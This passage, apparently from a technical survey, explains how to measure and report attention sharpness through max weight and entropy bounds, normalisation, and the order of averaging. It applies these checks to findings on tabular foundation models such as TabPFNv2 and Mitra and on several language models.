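where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to one. There are $n-1$ of them, so $H_{\text{rest}}$ is at most $\ln(n-1)$, and

$$-\ln p\;\le\;H\;\le\;h(p)+(1-p)\ln(n-1).$$

The entropy reaches the upper limit when all the other weights are equal. Sason and Verdú also give the best possible lower limit. When $p$ is at least one half, this limit is $h(p)$, reached when one other item holds all the remaining weight. When $p$ is smaller, the entropy is lowest when as many items as possible have weight $p$ and one more item holds whatever is left.

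| Max weight | Lowest entropy | Highest, 100 items | Highest, 1,000 items | Highest, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 4.18 | 6.03 | 7.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 5.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

If a head's entropy is below 0.69 nats, one item must have more than half the weight, so that item's class wins the head's vote. An item can also have more than half the weight when the entropy is higher, as in the head with a max weight of 0.7 and an entropy of 2.68.

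The limits can also be used to check published figures. Suppose a paper reports a max weight of 0.9 and an entropy of 1.5 for inputs with 2,000 items. The entropy can be at most 1.09 nats, and reaching 1.5 nats would take about 127,000 items. But if the paper measured entropy in bits, the value is equivalent to 1.04 nats, which is possible. If a pair is impossible in either unit, the two numbers must come from different distributions. For instance, the paper may have computed one per head and the other after pooling the heads.

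Published figures are usually averages. The ceiling also holds for averages, because it is a concave function of $p$, and the averaged form is Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory. If inputs vary in length, $n$ should be the largest length. The simple lower limit, $-\ln p$, also holds for averages, but $h(p)$ does not. If half the distributions have all their weight on one item and half have two equal weights, the mean max weight is 0.75 and the mean entropy is 0.35 nats, well below $h(0.75)=0.56$. Sason and Verdú cite a lower limit that does hold for averages: the mean entropy in bits is at least twice the difference between 1 and the mean max weight. The mean max weight of 0.925 in TabPFNv2 is inconsistent with the mean entropy of 1.756 that Biloš and colleagues give for the same layer. Whether that entropy is in nats or bits, it is above the ceiling of 0.84 nats for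 2,000 items.

When the max weight is close to 1, second-order measures add little information beyond it. At a max weight of 0.925, the inverse participation ratio must lie between 1.16 and 1.17 whatever the other weights are. The exponential of the entropy still depends on how the remaining weight is spread, and with 2,000 items it can be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.3.

### Dividing by the logarithm of the number of items

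The highest possible entropy depends on the input's length, rising from 2.3 nats with 10 items to 9.2 with 10,000. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied attention between groups of columns in TabPFN-2.5, a successor of TabPFNv2. Their two synthetic datasets gave 4 and 35 groups, so the highest possible entropies differed by a factor of about 2.6. To account for this, they divided each entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does the same for image patches and argues that the result is interpretable regardless of the number of patches.

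That holds at the two ends of the scale, where 0 means one item and 1 means uniform attention. In between, a normalised entropy of $c$ corresponds to $n^{c}$ effective items, so the count depends on $n$. One of the heads that Gupta and colleagues measured had a normalised entropy of 0.21 on both datasets, which is about 1.3 effective groups out of 4 on one and 2.1 out of 35 on the other.

A head that always divides its weight equally among five items has an entropy of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, at every length. Its normalised entropy falls from 0.70 with 10 items to 0.35 with 100 and 0.17 with 10,000, so the head looks sharper on longer inputs although its weight is still spread equally over five items. *DashAttention* (2026) gives the general result that if a mechanism keeps only the $k$ best items, its entropy is at most $\ln k$ and its normalised entropy tends to 0 as the input grows. *Long-Context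 Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a design that can behave this way, a substitute for the softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. If $k$ items share the highest score and lead the others by a sufficient margin, each receives exactly $1/k$ of the weight however long the input is.

Not dividing entropy by $\ln n$ can also mislead. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) fitted power laws to attention entropy in small transformers on sequences of 16 to 128 tokens. The entropy grew roughly as the length to the power 0.27 at every layer, whether the data had short-range or long-range structure. But the maximum possible entropy, $\ln n$, grows at about the same rate over this range, from 2.77 to 4.85. The common exponent may therefore reflect little more than the increase in maximum entropy.

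A third option is to compare differences in raw entropy on matched inputs. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) used the last 16 tokens of each of 100 passages as queries, lengthened the input only by adding earlier text, and compared each entropy with the same passage's entropy at about 8,000 tokens. This comparison distinguishes a uniform head from one that keeps reading five items, because going from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens raises the first head's entropy by $\ln 8$ (2.08 nats) and leaves the second's unchanged.

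Exponentiating a difference in entropy, measured in nats, gives the ratio between the effective numbers of items, which a percentage change in entropy can obscure. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), replacing a block of middle layers in the tabular model TabICL changed the entropy of any remaining layer by at most 0.11 nats. The paper describes this as roughly 1–2% of the total, but a difference of 0.11 nats changes the effective number of items by about 12%.

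Even with equal input lengths, entropy ceilings can differ because researchers count different items. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, reported raw entropy for three kinds of model solving grid puzzles. The distribution covered the whole prompt for two of them, but for the third, an encoder-decoder model, they kept only the weights on the test grid and rescaled them to sum to one. They point out that the ceilings are therefore the logarithms of different lengths. The encoder-decoder's entropy reached about 6.3 nats in some layers. If the test grid took up 600 tokens of a 4,000-token prompt, that would be 98% of the ceiling for the grid but 76% of the ceiling for the whole prompt. Rescaling also removes the information about how much of the original weight fell on the grid.

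Leaving out one item can change the result as much. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), the mean attention entropy of LLaMA-8B is 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. If those figures are in nats, the effective number of items rises from 3.4 to 13.6. A single distribution would have the same increase if its first token held about three-quarters of the weight.

### A minimum set to report

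For each distribution, the max weight should come first, because it bounds how far the output can be from the top item's value. The top item's position should be reported with it, because the measures in this section stay the same when the weights are rearranged among the items, so they can't distinguish a relevant item from an attention sink.

Shannon entropy, computed in nats over the same items, also reflects how the remaining weight is distributed, which the max weight does not. The consistency check needs both values. Raw entropy is preferable to normalised entropy because anyone who knows $n$ can divide it by $\ln n$ or take its exponential later.

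The number of items is the next thing to record, along with the rule for including them. A reader needs that number to compute the maximum possible entropy and the score lead that a given max weight implies.

When the max weight is below one half, it is worth also reporting how many items are needed to reach 0.9 of the weight, since this distinguishes a head that reads three items from one that spreads its attention over hundreds. The inverse participation ratio and Rényi-2 entropy are optional. They help in studying how easily attention shifts with the scores, but they give almost no information beyond the max weight when attention is sharp, and they understate the tail when it is not.

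## Recording attention over many inputs and averaging it

A study of a whole model has to handle many attention distributions. By Biloš and colleagues' token count, a table with 10 columns passes through TabPFNv2's attention between rows as 30 separate streams. With six heads in each of 12 layers, this makes 2,160 distributions for every new row. A summary such as a mean max weight depends on which distributions are averaged and on the order of the calculation's steps.

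### The position, heads and items to record

A language model computes the logits for the first token of the answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt, so that last token is the query position to record. Attention at the first answer token, one position later, helps predict the token after it. If the answer has several tokens, each has its own query position.

A tabular model with one token per cell has more candidate positions. To find the right one in TabPFN-2.5, Gupta and colleagues corrupted an input, then restored the internal vectors from an uncorrupted run at one position at a time. With a single test row, there were 265 positions. Restoring the row's label position recovered the whole prediction, and restoring any other had a negligible effect. With 64 test rows at once, no single position was enough, as expected if each row's prediction depends on its own label position.

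Including other positions in the average can hide a sharp readout. Gupta and colleagues average entropy over every query position in each row, and in their larger dataset the label is one of 35 positions. If normalised entropy were 0 at the label position and 0.9 at all the others, the average would be 0.87.

However, the label position is not always the most informative. Mitra, another tabular model that Biloš and colleagues studied, keeps each row's label in a separate slot. In version 1.1, an attention-weighted vote reached about 0.81 accuracy with weights averaged over all the slots, but only about 0.74 with the label slot alone. Biloš and colleagues attribute the difference to attention between columns, which mixes label and feature information within each row. Recording every stream separately and deciding later how to combine them is therefore safer.

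Recording every layer and head is also practical when only one query position matters. But if a researcher picks the sharpest head after looking at the results, its average sharpness will be too high, because it ranked first partly by chance. Choosing the head on half the datasets and reporting its sharpness on the other half avoids this. Li, Wu and colleagues instead fixed one middle layer in advance for their main comparisons.

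The items also need a definition. In a table they are the labelled rows, but in a few-shot prompt they can be tokens or whole examples, and the choice changes the result. For instance, a head that divides its weight equally between two tokens of the same example has a max weight of 0.5 over tokens and 1 over examples. If the question is which example the model uses, the weights within each example should be summed first.

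Many released tabular models also average several passes over differently arranged copies of the table. Biloš and colleagues turned off this averaging in Mitra to measure a single model.

### Recovering the weights from fast attention code

Fast attention code does not return the attention weights. An early version of the attention function in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, returned them with the output unless the user switched them off (*Initial private SDP interface and naive composite impl*). A later change removed the option to return them. According to the description reproduced on SemanticDiff, a site for viewing code changes, the function mainly serves to call fused kernels, which save memory by not storing the weights.

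A fused kernel is a single program on the graphics processor that carries out all the steps of attention. It goes through the keys in blocks. For each query it keeps the highest score $m$ so far, the running sum $\ell=\sum_j e^{s_j-m}$, and the running weighted sum of the values. When a block contains a higher score, the program rescales both sums. At the end it divides the weighted sum by $\ell$, having already discarded the individual scores.

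For an input of 32,000 tokens, one layer with 32 heads has about 33 billion attention weights, which take up 66 gigabytes at two bytes each. The weights for a single query position take up only about 2 megabytes, so a researcher can run the fast code as usual and recompute the weights for just the position of interest.

Biloš and colleagues did this for Mitra. They put a wrapper around the attention step at layer 9. Whenever new rows attended to labelled rows, the wrapper also computed the attention weights from the queries and keys. It passed on the original output, so Mitra's predictions stayed the same.

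The recomputed weights are correct only if the queries and keys are the ones the model compares. Many models rotate or normalise these vectors after the learned matrices produce them, so the recomputation has to come after those steps. It also has to use the same scaling and the same mask, which determines which items a position may attend to. A simple check is to multiply the recomputed weights by the values and compare the result with the head's real output. Any difference beyond rounding error means a step is missing.

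Heads may also share keys. The PyTorch documentation for *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* has an example based on the language model Llama 3, with 32 query heads and 8 key heads. Four query heads share each key head, so the recomputation has to use each set of keys four times, which gives 32 attention distributions, one per query head.

Numerical precision matters most when attention is sharp. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a weight of 0.999 rounds to 1. Computing the softmax in 32 bits avoids this. To make their runs repeatable, Biloš and colleagues turned off a faster but less precise mode of arithmetic, and the logits from consecutive runs then agreed to within one millionth. Such close agreement makes it easy to confirm that a wrapper has not changed the model's output.

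### Layers without ordinary attention weights

Some layers use a sliding window, in which each position can attend only to the most recent tokens. The number of items a head can attend to is then at most the size of the window, not the length of the prompt. With a window of 128 tokens and a prompt of 4,000, a head that spreads its weight evenly over the window has the maximum entropy, 4.85 nats, but dividing by $\ln 4000$ gives 0.585, which makes the head look fairly selective. An example outside the window gets no weight because the head cannot reach it, so the lack of weight is not evidence that the head treats it as irrelevant.

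Linear-attention layers may have no attention distribution to measure. These layers compress all earlier keys and values into one running summary, which the query reads. One can often compute a coefficient for each earlier item, but the coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one, so max weight and entropy have no clear meaning for them. In a model that alternates linear and softmax layers, the results should list the linear layers as "not applicable" rather than as diffuse.

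A third variation adds a learned sink term $b$ to the softmax:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

With a sink term, the weights on the items add up to less than one because the sink takes the rest. Suppose the sink term takes 0.95, one item 0.048 and all the others together 0.002. Rescaling the item weights to sum to one raises the max weight to 0.96, although the head passes on less than a twentieth of that item's value. Any rescaled figure should therefore appear with the total weight on the items before rescaling. The same applies when a researcher leaves out an ordinary token that acts as an attention sink.

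### Averaging the measures instead of the weights

Suppose 100 queries each put all their weight on a different labelled row. Each distribution has zero entropy, so the mean entropy is also zero. Averaging the weights first gives a uniform distribution over 100 rows, whose entropy is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. The averaged weights make the head look as diffuse as possible, although it attended to only one row on each query.

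Gupta and colleagues warn against averaging attention over inputs before measuring how sharp it is. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of the averaged attention is never lower than the average of the entropies for each input. The maximum weight is convex, so averaging first can lower it but never raise it. Both errors make attention look more diffuse than it is.

The difference between the two entropies is itself useful. As Gupta and colleagues note, the mean entropy per query is the conditional entropy of the attended item given the query. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged weights gives the mutual information between query and item:

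$$H(\bar a)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}H\big(a^{(q)}\big)=I(\text{item};\text{query}),$$

where $a^{(q)}$ is the distribution for query $q$ and $\bar a$ is the average of all $N$ distributions. In the example the difference is 4.6 nats, because the query fully determines the item. For a head that always attends to the first token, both entropies are zero and so is the difference. A sharp head with a difference near zero attends to the same item whatever the query is, which is not what one would expect of a lookup.

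This calculation only works for queries over the same items. The seventh row of one table is unrelated to the seventh row of another, so averaging the attention weights position by position across tables produces a meaningless distribution.

Averaging over heads has the same effect as averaging over queries. The next table compares the possible orders for one layer with six heads and 100 items.

| What the six heads do | Mean of the heads' max weights | Max weight after averaging the heads | Largest max weight of any head | Mean entropy (nats) | Entropy after averaging the heads (nats) |
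|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attend to the same item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each attends to a different item | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 1.79 |
| All divide their weight between the same two items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One attends to a single item, five are uniform | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 | 3.84 | 4.25 |

After averaging, six perfectly sharp heads have a maximum weight of one sixth, almost the same as that of a layer with five uniform heads. The entropy of their averaged attention is also higher than that of six heads that each divide their weight between two items.

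Averaging over heads before computing the entropy is nevertheless common. Li, Wu and colleagues do it for each token of a language model's response. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, do it at the current position to choose a layer. Their method compares the model's final prediction with one from an earlier layer to reduce factual errors, and one version picks the layer with the lowest entropy. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 heads per layer, if each head in a layer attended to a different token, the averaged attention would have an entropy of 3.47 nats. The method would instead choose a layer whose heads all spread their attention over the same few tokens. A low value therefore shows that the heads are sharp and also agree, which may suit the purpose of Sakai and colleagues but is a different property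 from the sharpness of individual heads.

Averaging over the heads in a layer can hide large differences between them. Biloš and colleagues computed a separate vote for each head at layer 9 of TabPFNv2. On a table of credit risks, one head's vote correlated at 0.951 with the model's predicted probabilities, and another's at −0.432.

The vote only adds up weights, so averaging the heads' weights and then voting gives the same probabilities as voting with each head and averaging the results. Biloš and colleagues could therefore safely average Mitra's weights over heads and slots to test the voting rule, but those averages would not be a sound measure of sharpness.

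### Taking the maximum too early

The opposite mistake is to take the largest max weight over all heads or positions for each input and then average these maxima. If each input makes a different one of six heads sharp, with a weight of 0.95, while the other five stay at 0.2, the average of the maxima is 0.95, even though the typical head's mean max weight is only 0.325.

The problem grows with the number of distributions. With 30 streams and six heads, one layer of TabPFNv2 has 180 distributions for each new row. If each had an independent 1% chance of being sharp, at least one would be sharp for 84% of the rows. Taking the maximum over heads is a valid way to test whether any head attends sharply, but then the baseline has to use the same maximum, and researchers should report whether the maximum always comes from the same head.

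Either mistake could explain the mismatch in the figures for layer 9 of TabPFNv2, where a mean max weight of 0.925 is incompatible with a mean entropy of 1.756. The max weight may have come from the sharpest head for each query and the entropy from an average over all six heads, in which case the heads would be mostly diffuse. Alternatively, the max weight may have been averaged over individual heads and the entropy computed from head-averaged weights. All the heads would then be sharp, since six sharp heads on six different rows have a combined entropy of about 1.8 nats. Biloš and colleagues do not report the order of averaging, so it is unclear which case applies.

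### Datasets as the unit, and intervals

Queries from the same table share the same labelled rows, so their attention distributions are not independent observations. In their main results, Biloš and colleagues average over random splits within each dataset and then over the 49 datasets, so every dataset counts equally. They use 20% of each table as queries, so a table of 150 rows has 30 queries and one of 2,000 rows has 400. Pooling all the queries would give the larger table about 13 times the influence of the smaller one.

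Even datasets can be related, as six of the 49 are versions of the same collection of digits with different features. Biloš and colleagues repeated some of their robustness tests without those six. For a language model, the unit corresponding to a dataset would be the task or the prompt template, since thousands of tokens from a few prompts amount to only a few independent samples.

The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming the shape of the distribution. It draws 49 datasets at random from the 49, with replacement, computes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form the interval. When comparing two layers, it is better to resample the per-dataset differences between them, because a dataset that is easy for one layer may be easy for the other. For the max weight at layer 9, the standard deviation across datasets is 0.078, which implies a 95%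 interval of roughly 0.90 to 0.95.

The mean should be reported with its spread. Biloš and colleagues add that the middle half of the max weights lies between 0.89 and 0.97 and that only two datasets fall below 0.80, so the high average does not come from a few extreme tables. The variation between queries within a table should also be reported. A useful figure is the share of queries on which one item has more than half the weight, which is enough to decide the head's vote.

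### Baselines

A max weight is hard to interpret without a baseline. One option is a copy of the model with random weights. Biloš and colleagues use such copies as a control for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, and the same control works for attention. But this baseline is easy to beat, because untrained queries and keys usually produce small differences in score and nearly uniform attention. Beating it shows only that training made the head sharper.

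The first layer of the same model is a more demanding comparison because it has had the same training. In TabPFNv2, the mean entropy falls from 3.126 at the first layer to 1.756 at layer 9. If both are in nats, the effective number of items falls from about 23 to about 6. The order of averaging may be uncertain, but it is presumably the same for both layers, so the comparison is more reliable than either number alone.

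Shuffling the labels among the labelled rows before running the model tests what the sharpness depends on. If attention stays just as sharp, the head is probably matching features and taking little account of whether the labels make sense. Biloš and colleagues instead shuffle after the run, comparing the vote with 1,000 random rearrangements of the rows. This shows whether the weights and labels belong together, but it can't test what the sharpness depends on, because the rearrangement leaves sharpness unchanged.

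Inputs should also have the same number of items, since the same lead in attention score gives a higher maximum weight when there are fewer items. With 80% of each table used as labelled rows, the tables in this benchmark provide between 120 and 1,600 such rows. A lead that gives the top row a weight of 0.925 among 1,600 rows gives it 0.994 among 120. Drawing the same number of labelled rows from every table removes this difference.

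Li, Wu and colleagues handle varying lengths by ranking tokens only against others in the same response. They also tried a version that keeps the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights. This equalises the number of items once the text is long enough, but for a token thousands of positions into a response, it leaves out all the recent text.

### The procedure in pseudocode

The procedure below stores a few numbers per attention distribution and discards the weights. Li, Wu and colleagues also avoid storing full attention weights, and they log token-level details for only three responses at a time. The variable `kept` holds the share of attention that falls on the chosen items.

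```
fix in advance: the answer position, the items that count, their number n

for each dataset:
  for each random seed:
    draw n labelled items and a set of queries
    for each query:
      run the model and capture q at the answer position,
        all k and v, and each head's output o
      for each layer, head and (in a table model) stream:
        s = scale * (q · k), with the model's own mask    # 32-bit
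        a = softmax(s), including any learned sink term
        stop if sum(a * v) differs from o beyond rounding error
        kept = total of a over the items that count
        b = (a on those items) / kept
        save max(b), position of max(b), entropy(b), kept
    average the saved measures over queries,
      separately for each layer, head and stream
  average over seeds

for each layer, head and stream:
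  report the mean, median and quartiles over datasets
  report the share of queries with kept * max(b) > 0.5
  redraw the datasets with replacement 10,000 times and
    report the middle 95% of the resulting means

repeat everything with random model weights,
  and again with labels shuffled before the run
```

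## Finding the sharp layer

That procedure gives a max weight and an entropy for every layer. The next step is to find the layer where the model reads its answer from the labelled rows, and the sharpest layer is the obvious candidate. Biloš and colleagues compared layers in three tabular models. They measured sharpness and tracked where the answer first appears in each model.

### Three models and 59 tables

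| Model | Parameters | Layers | Tokens | Heads for attention between rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 7.2 million | 12 | one per cell | 6 |
| Mitra | 75.7 million | 12 | one per cell, plus one label slot per row | 4 |
| TabICLv2 | 27.6 million | 3 + 3 + 12 | one per row in the last 12 layers | 8 |

TabPFNv2 processes three differently scaled copies of the table, so 10 columns become 30 streams. It also adds a positional signal to each column to distinguish it from the others.

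Mitra has a similar layout but no positional signal, so reordering the columns leaves its predictions unchanged apart from rounding error. Its two released versions, v1 and v1.1, have the same architecture but were trained on different mixtures of synthetic tables.

TabICLv2 adds the labels only after its first layers have compressed each row into one vector. It then passes the rows through 12 more layers, which hold about 95% of its parameters.

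The benchmark has 49 classification tables: 42 from the public repository OpenML, three from the software library scikit-learn and four synthetic ones, including a control with random labels. Each table has 150 to 2,000 rows, 4 to 256 columns and 2 to 10 classes, and 24 have only two classes. Ten more OpenML tables, with 517 to 1,538 rows, test regression, in which the model predicts a number.

### Sharpness by depth

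Biloš and colleagues number TabPFNv2's twelve layers from 0 to 11. Layer 9, the tenth, is the sharpest on all 49 classification tables, with a mean max weight of 0.925 and a mean entropy of 1.756.

The regression version of TabPFNv2 has much softer attention. At layer 9, its mean max weight is about 0.26 and its mean entropy is about 3.8 nats, equivalent to about 45 equally weighted rows. With 1,230 rows, a mean max weight of 0.26 is compatible with a mean entropy anywhere from 1.3 to 5.8 nats. Biloš and colleagues attribute the softness to the bias-variance trade-off for numerical targets. Collins and colleagues' theory predicts the same effect, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise in numerical labels.

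A layer can take part in the readout without having the sharpest attention. On most of the regression tables, attention is sharpest at layer 6 or 7, but an attention-weighted average of the known values at layer 9 tracks the model's predictions on nine of the ten tables. The exception is a table of forest fires, on which the model predicts no better than the mean. The study doesn't report this average for layers 6 and 7, so they might track the predictions as well or better.

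TabICLv2's regression attention is close to uniform throughout its last 12 layers. The mean entropy ranges from 6.53 nats at the last layer to 6.66 at the third, which corresponds to an effective number of rows between about 690 and 780. The maximum entropy for 1,024 rows is 6.93 nats. The true maximum is probably lower, because if 80% of each table serves as labelled rows, the average of $\ln n$ over the ten tables is 6.71.

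The mean entropies are so close to the ceiling that they could hide few sharp heads. Even with the ceiling at 6.93 nats, no more than 6% of the distributions could have all their weight on one row. Averaging the heads before computing the entropy couldn't explain the result either. Pooling eight heads this way raises the entropy by at most $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, so the average head would still have an entropy of at least 4.45 nats, equivalent to even attention over 86 rows.

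Ranking layers by sharpness always puts one first, even in a model like TabICLv2's classifier. Biloš and colleagues took a vote at that model's sharpest layer on each table, and the vote gave the right class only 47% of the time. So the sharpest layer is worth pursuing only if it is also sharp in absolute terms.

### One row or about six

It is unclear how sharp TabPFNv2's layer 9 is in absolute terms, because its published average maximum attention weight and average entropy contradict each other. With at most 1,600 labelled rows per table, that maximum weight implies a mean entropy of no more than 0.82 nats, but the published value is 1.756 nats. An entropy that high would require over 400 million labelled rows, or about 320,000 if the unit were bits.

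Taken alone, the max weight implies that a new row reads essentially one labelled row. The entropy is equivalent to about six equally weighted rows, and it allows a mean max weight anywhere between 0.17 and 0.82. The order of averaging could explain the mismatch in the two ways described earlier or in a third, and each implies quite different behaviour:

| Source of the max weight | Source of the entropy | What the heads at layer 9 would be doing |
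|---|---|---|
| Average over single heads | Weights pooled over the six heads | Each head reads about one row, and together they cover the equivalent of three to five |
| Sharpest head for each new row | Average over single heads | One head reads one row, and the others spread over the equivalent of seven or eight each |
| Label column only | Average over all columns | The label position reads one row, and other positions read about six |

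A mean max weight of 0.925 limits the mean entropy to between 0.10 and 0.82 nats, which gives the ranges in the first two explanations. In the first, the rest of the 1.756 nats has to come from disagreement between heads. In the second, the five other heads have to make up the difference.

Another result in the same study suggests that the attention is broad. For each new row, Biloš and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the layer-9 weights on the labelled rows from distances between the rows' layer-8 vectors. On average, these distances explained 48% of the variance in the weights. Such a good fit would be very surprising if one row held nearly all the weight. When a single row out of $n$ stands out, a linear function of distance can explain at most

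$$R^2=\frac{z^2}{n-1}$$

of the variance, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations between that row's distance and the average distance. With 600 labelled rows, an $R^2$ of 0.48 requires a $z$ of 17. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, the nearest of 600 rows is only about 3 standard deviations from the average, which gives an $R^2$ below 0.02. Dividing the weight equally among the six nearest rows raises it to only about 0.07.

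The weights in this fit were therefore probably spread over many more than six rows. This is evidence against the first explanation, because pooling six heads that each read one row would spread the weight over at most six rows. The evidence is not conclusive, because the fit may have used weights pooled in some other way. A direct answer would require each head's maximum weight and entropy at the label position, which anyone can compute from the released model.

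The choice of layer does not depend on the order of averaging, which was presumably the same at every layer. It is still unclear whether "sharpest" means one row, six rows or dozens.

### Locating the readout without using sharpness

A probe can locate the answer without using attention weights. At each layer, Biloš and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the class from the labelled rows' internal vectors, then applied it to the new rows. In TabPFNv2, the probe's accuracy jumped from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. They varied the strength of the probe's regularisation, the penalty that keeps its coefficients small, by a factor of 10,000, and the jump was at least 0.29 at every setting.

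| Position of the layer | TabPFNv2 | Mitra v1 | Mitra v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 8th | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 9th | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10th | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 11th | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 12th | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Model's own accuracy | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

TabPFNv2's early layers may contain information about the class despite the probe's low accuracy before the jump. At nearly all of these layers, the probe does worse than always guessing the most common class, which would be right about 50% of the time. This is probably because of the position being probed. At the input, the analysed vectors had an effective rank of zero, meaning that they did not differ between rows. This would be true of the label cells of new rows, because they all start out blank. The probe learns from rows whose label cells contain the answer,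 so it has no class information to use in a new row's label cell until the model has filled it in.

If so, the jump marks the layer at which a new row acquires a class in the same form as the given labels. We would expect this from a model that copies a label or takes a vote, so the probe is a good way to find the layer where either happens. It could still miss an answer that an earlier layer stores in a different form. Researchers could check for that by training a second probe on new rows whose true classes they know.

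TabPFNv2's last layer is an example of a format change. The probe's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% there, although the model's output stage, which reads the same layer, is right 85% of the time. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have found weak evidence of an answer and no evidence of where it came from.

Biloš and colleagues describe Mitra as having a similar late jump, but the probe's accuracy on Mitra climbs gradually and gains less than 0.01 between the eighth and ninth layers of v1. The difference may come partly from the method. For Mitra they averaged the vectors over the feature positions and left out the label slot, so the new rows differed from one another from the start. (They also numbered Mitra's layers from 1, which makes its layer 9 the ninth and TabPFNv2's layer 9 the tenth.)

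A second way to find the readout is to compute an attention-weighted vote at each layer and see where it begins to track the model's output. In TabPFNv2, the correlation between the vote and the output is flat through layer 8, jumps at layer 9 and stays high through layer 11. The first layer of such a plateau is the most informative because once a new row contains an answer, later layers may attend to labelled rows of the same class because of that answer. Their votes would then match the output without having produced it.

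For TabPFNv2's classifier, sharpness, the probe and the vote all point to layer 9. The probe and the vote agree less well for Mitra. In v1, the vote is about equally accurate at the eighth, ninth, tenth and twelfth layers, and about 7 percentage points worse at the eleventh. In v1.1, the vote is most accurate at the last layer, almost 8 points better than at the ninth, although the probe still peaks at the ninth. Since the two versions share an architecture, the position of the readout must depend partly on training. The study doesn't report max weights or entropies for Mitra, so we don't know whether its ninth or last layer is sharp.

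TabICLv2 has no comparable late step. A probe is already right 81% of the time before the last 12 layers. A five-nearest-neighbour rule applied to the row vectors scores 0.824 after the first of these layers and 0.856 after the last, close to the model's 0.864.

Removing parts of the model to see which removal does the most damage is a poor way to find the readout. When Biloš and colleagues disabled one MLP at a time in TabPFNv2 and retrained the probe at layer 9, disabling the MLP in layer 0 lowered the probe's performance by 48 percentage points, while disabling the one in layer 9 lowered it by only 6. Later layers depend on layer 0's output, so disabling its MLP does great damage even though no answer has formed there.

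### Entropy profiles in language models

In language models, attention entropy does not simply fall with depth. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it in two Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. They used 100 prompts from each of 11 tasks, including mathematics, programming and finding facts in long texts. For each head, they computed the entropy at the last prompt token and divided it by the logarithm of the prompt's length, then averaged the results over the heads in each layer. Because they computed entropy before averaging, a layer whose heads attend sharply to different tokens does not look diffuse. Dividing by the logarithm does not distort the comparison between layers, because a prompt has the same length in every layer.

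Entropy went through three phases in all three models. It dropped steeply in the first layers, rose gradually and then declined in the middle layers, and rose again in the deep layers before falling just ahead of the output. An average over the last quarter of the layers could therefore combine a local peak with the low point that follows it.

The profile was much the same on all 11 tasks, which limits its use for finding a readout. If a layer's entropy is equally low when the model solves an equation and when it looks up a fact, low entropy there is not specific to retrieval. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the architecture, partly because the two Qwen3 models, which have the same number of layers and heads, have similar entropy maps, while the Llama model's map differs. But both Qwen3 models come from the same developer, so similar training could also explain the resemblance.

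A layer's average is also a poor guide to its individual heads. In the smaller Qwen3 model, which has 448 heads in 28 layers, only three heads had a normalised entropy below 0.06 on every task. For a prompt of 3,000 tokens, that means an effective number of at most 1.6 tokens. These heads were in the fourth, twenty-fifth and last layers, and they mostly acted as attention sinks or attended to nearby tokens. Four heads, all in the first two layers, stayed above 0.5 on every task. Disabling those four generally hurt performance more than disabling the sharp heads or a random selection. Chen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier pruning method that removed high-entropy heads with little loss, and note that its developers had tested it only on sentiment classification.

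In *S³*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) present a way to merge a model that reasons at length with one that answers more directly. To explain the merged model's shorter answers, they measured attention entropy in only the last four of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. Averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems, the entropy was 0.873 nats for the directly answering version and 0.878 for the reasoning version.

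An entropy of 0.873 nats is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 2.4 tokens, and it implies that the largest weight averages at least 0.42. This is sharp for texts that run to thousands of tokens, but much of the sharpness could come from an attention sink, such as the first token in LLaMA-8B. Ma and colleagues chose the last four layers because earlier work had linked late layers to reasoning. Without figures for the other 32 layers, their result cannot show that the last four are especially sharp.

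In 2020, by contrast, Ramsauer and colleagues found that the higher layers of the transformers they examined mostly averaged over subsets of tokens, which would make late attention moderately diffuse. The older and newer studies differ in their models, query positions and treatment of the first token, so they do not establish whether newer language models have sharper late layers than older ones.

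### Which layers to search

It is reasonable to start looking in the final layers, but the sharp layer may be earlier. In TabPFNv2's classifier, a search of the last two layers would have missed layer 9. The regression version is usually sharpest at the seventh or eighth of its twelve layers. Looking at a fixed fraction of the depth is no safer, since Mitra's best layer for a vote moved when only the training data changed. Biloš and colleagues left out TabPFN's later 24-layer versions because of their licences, so there is no basis for assuming that their twentieth layer does what the tenth does in TabPFNv2.

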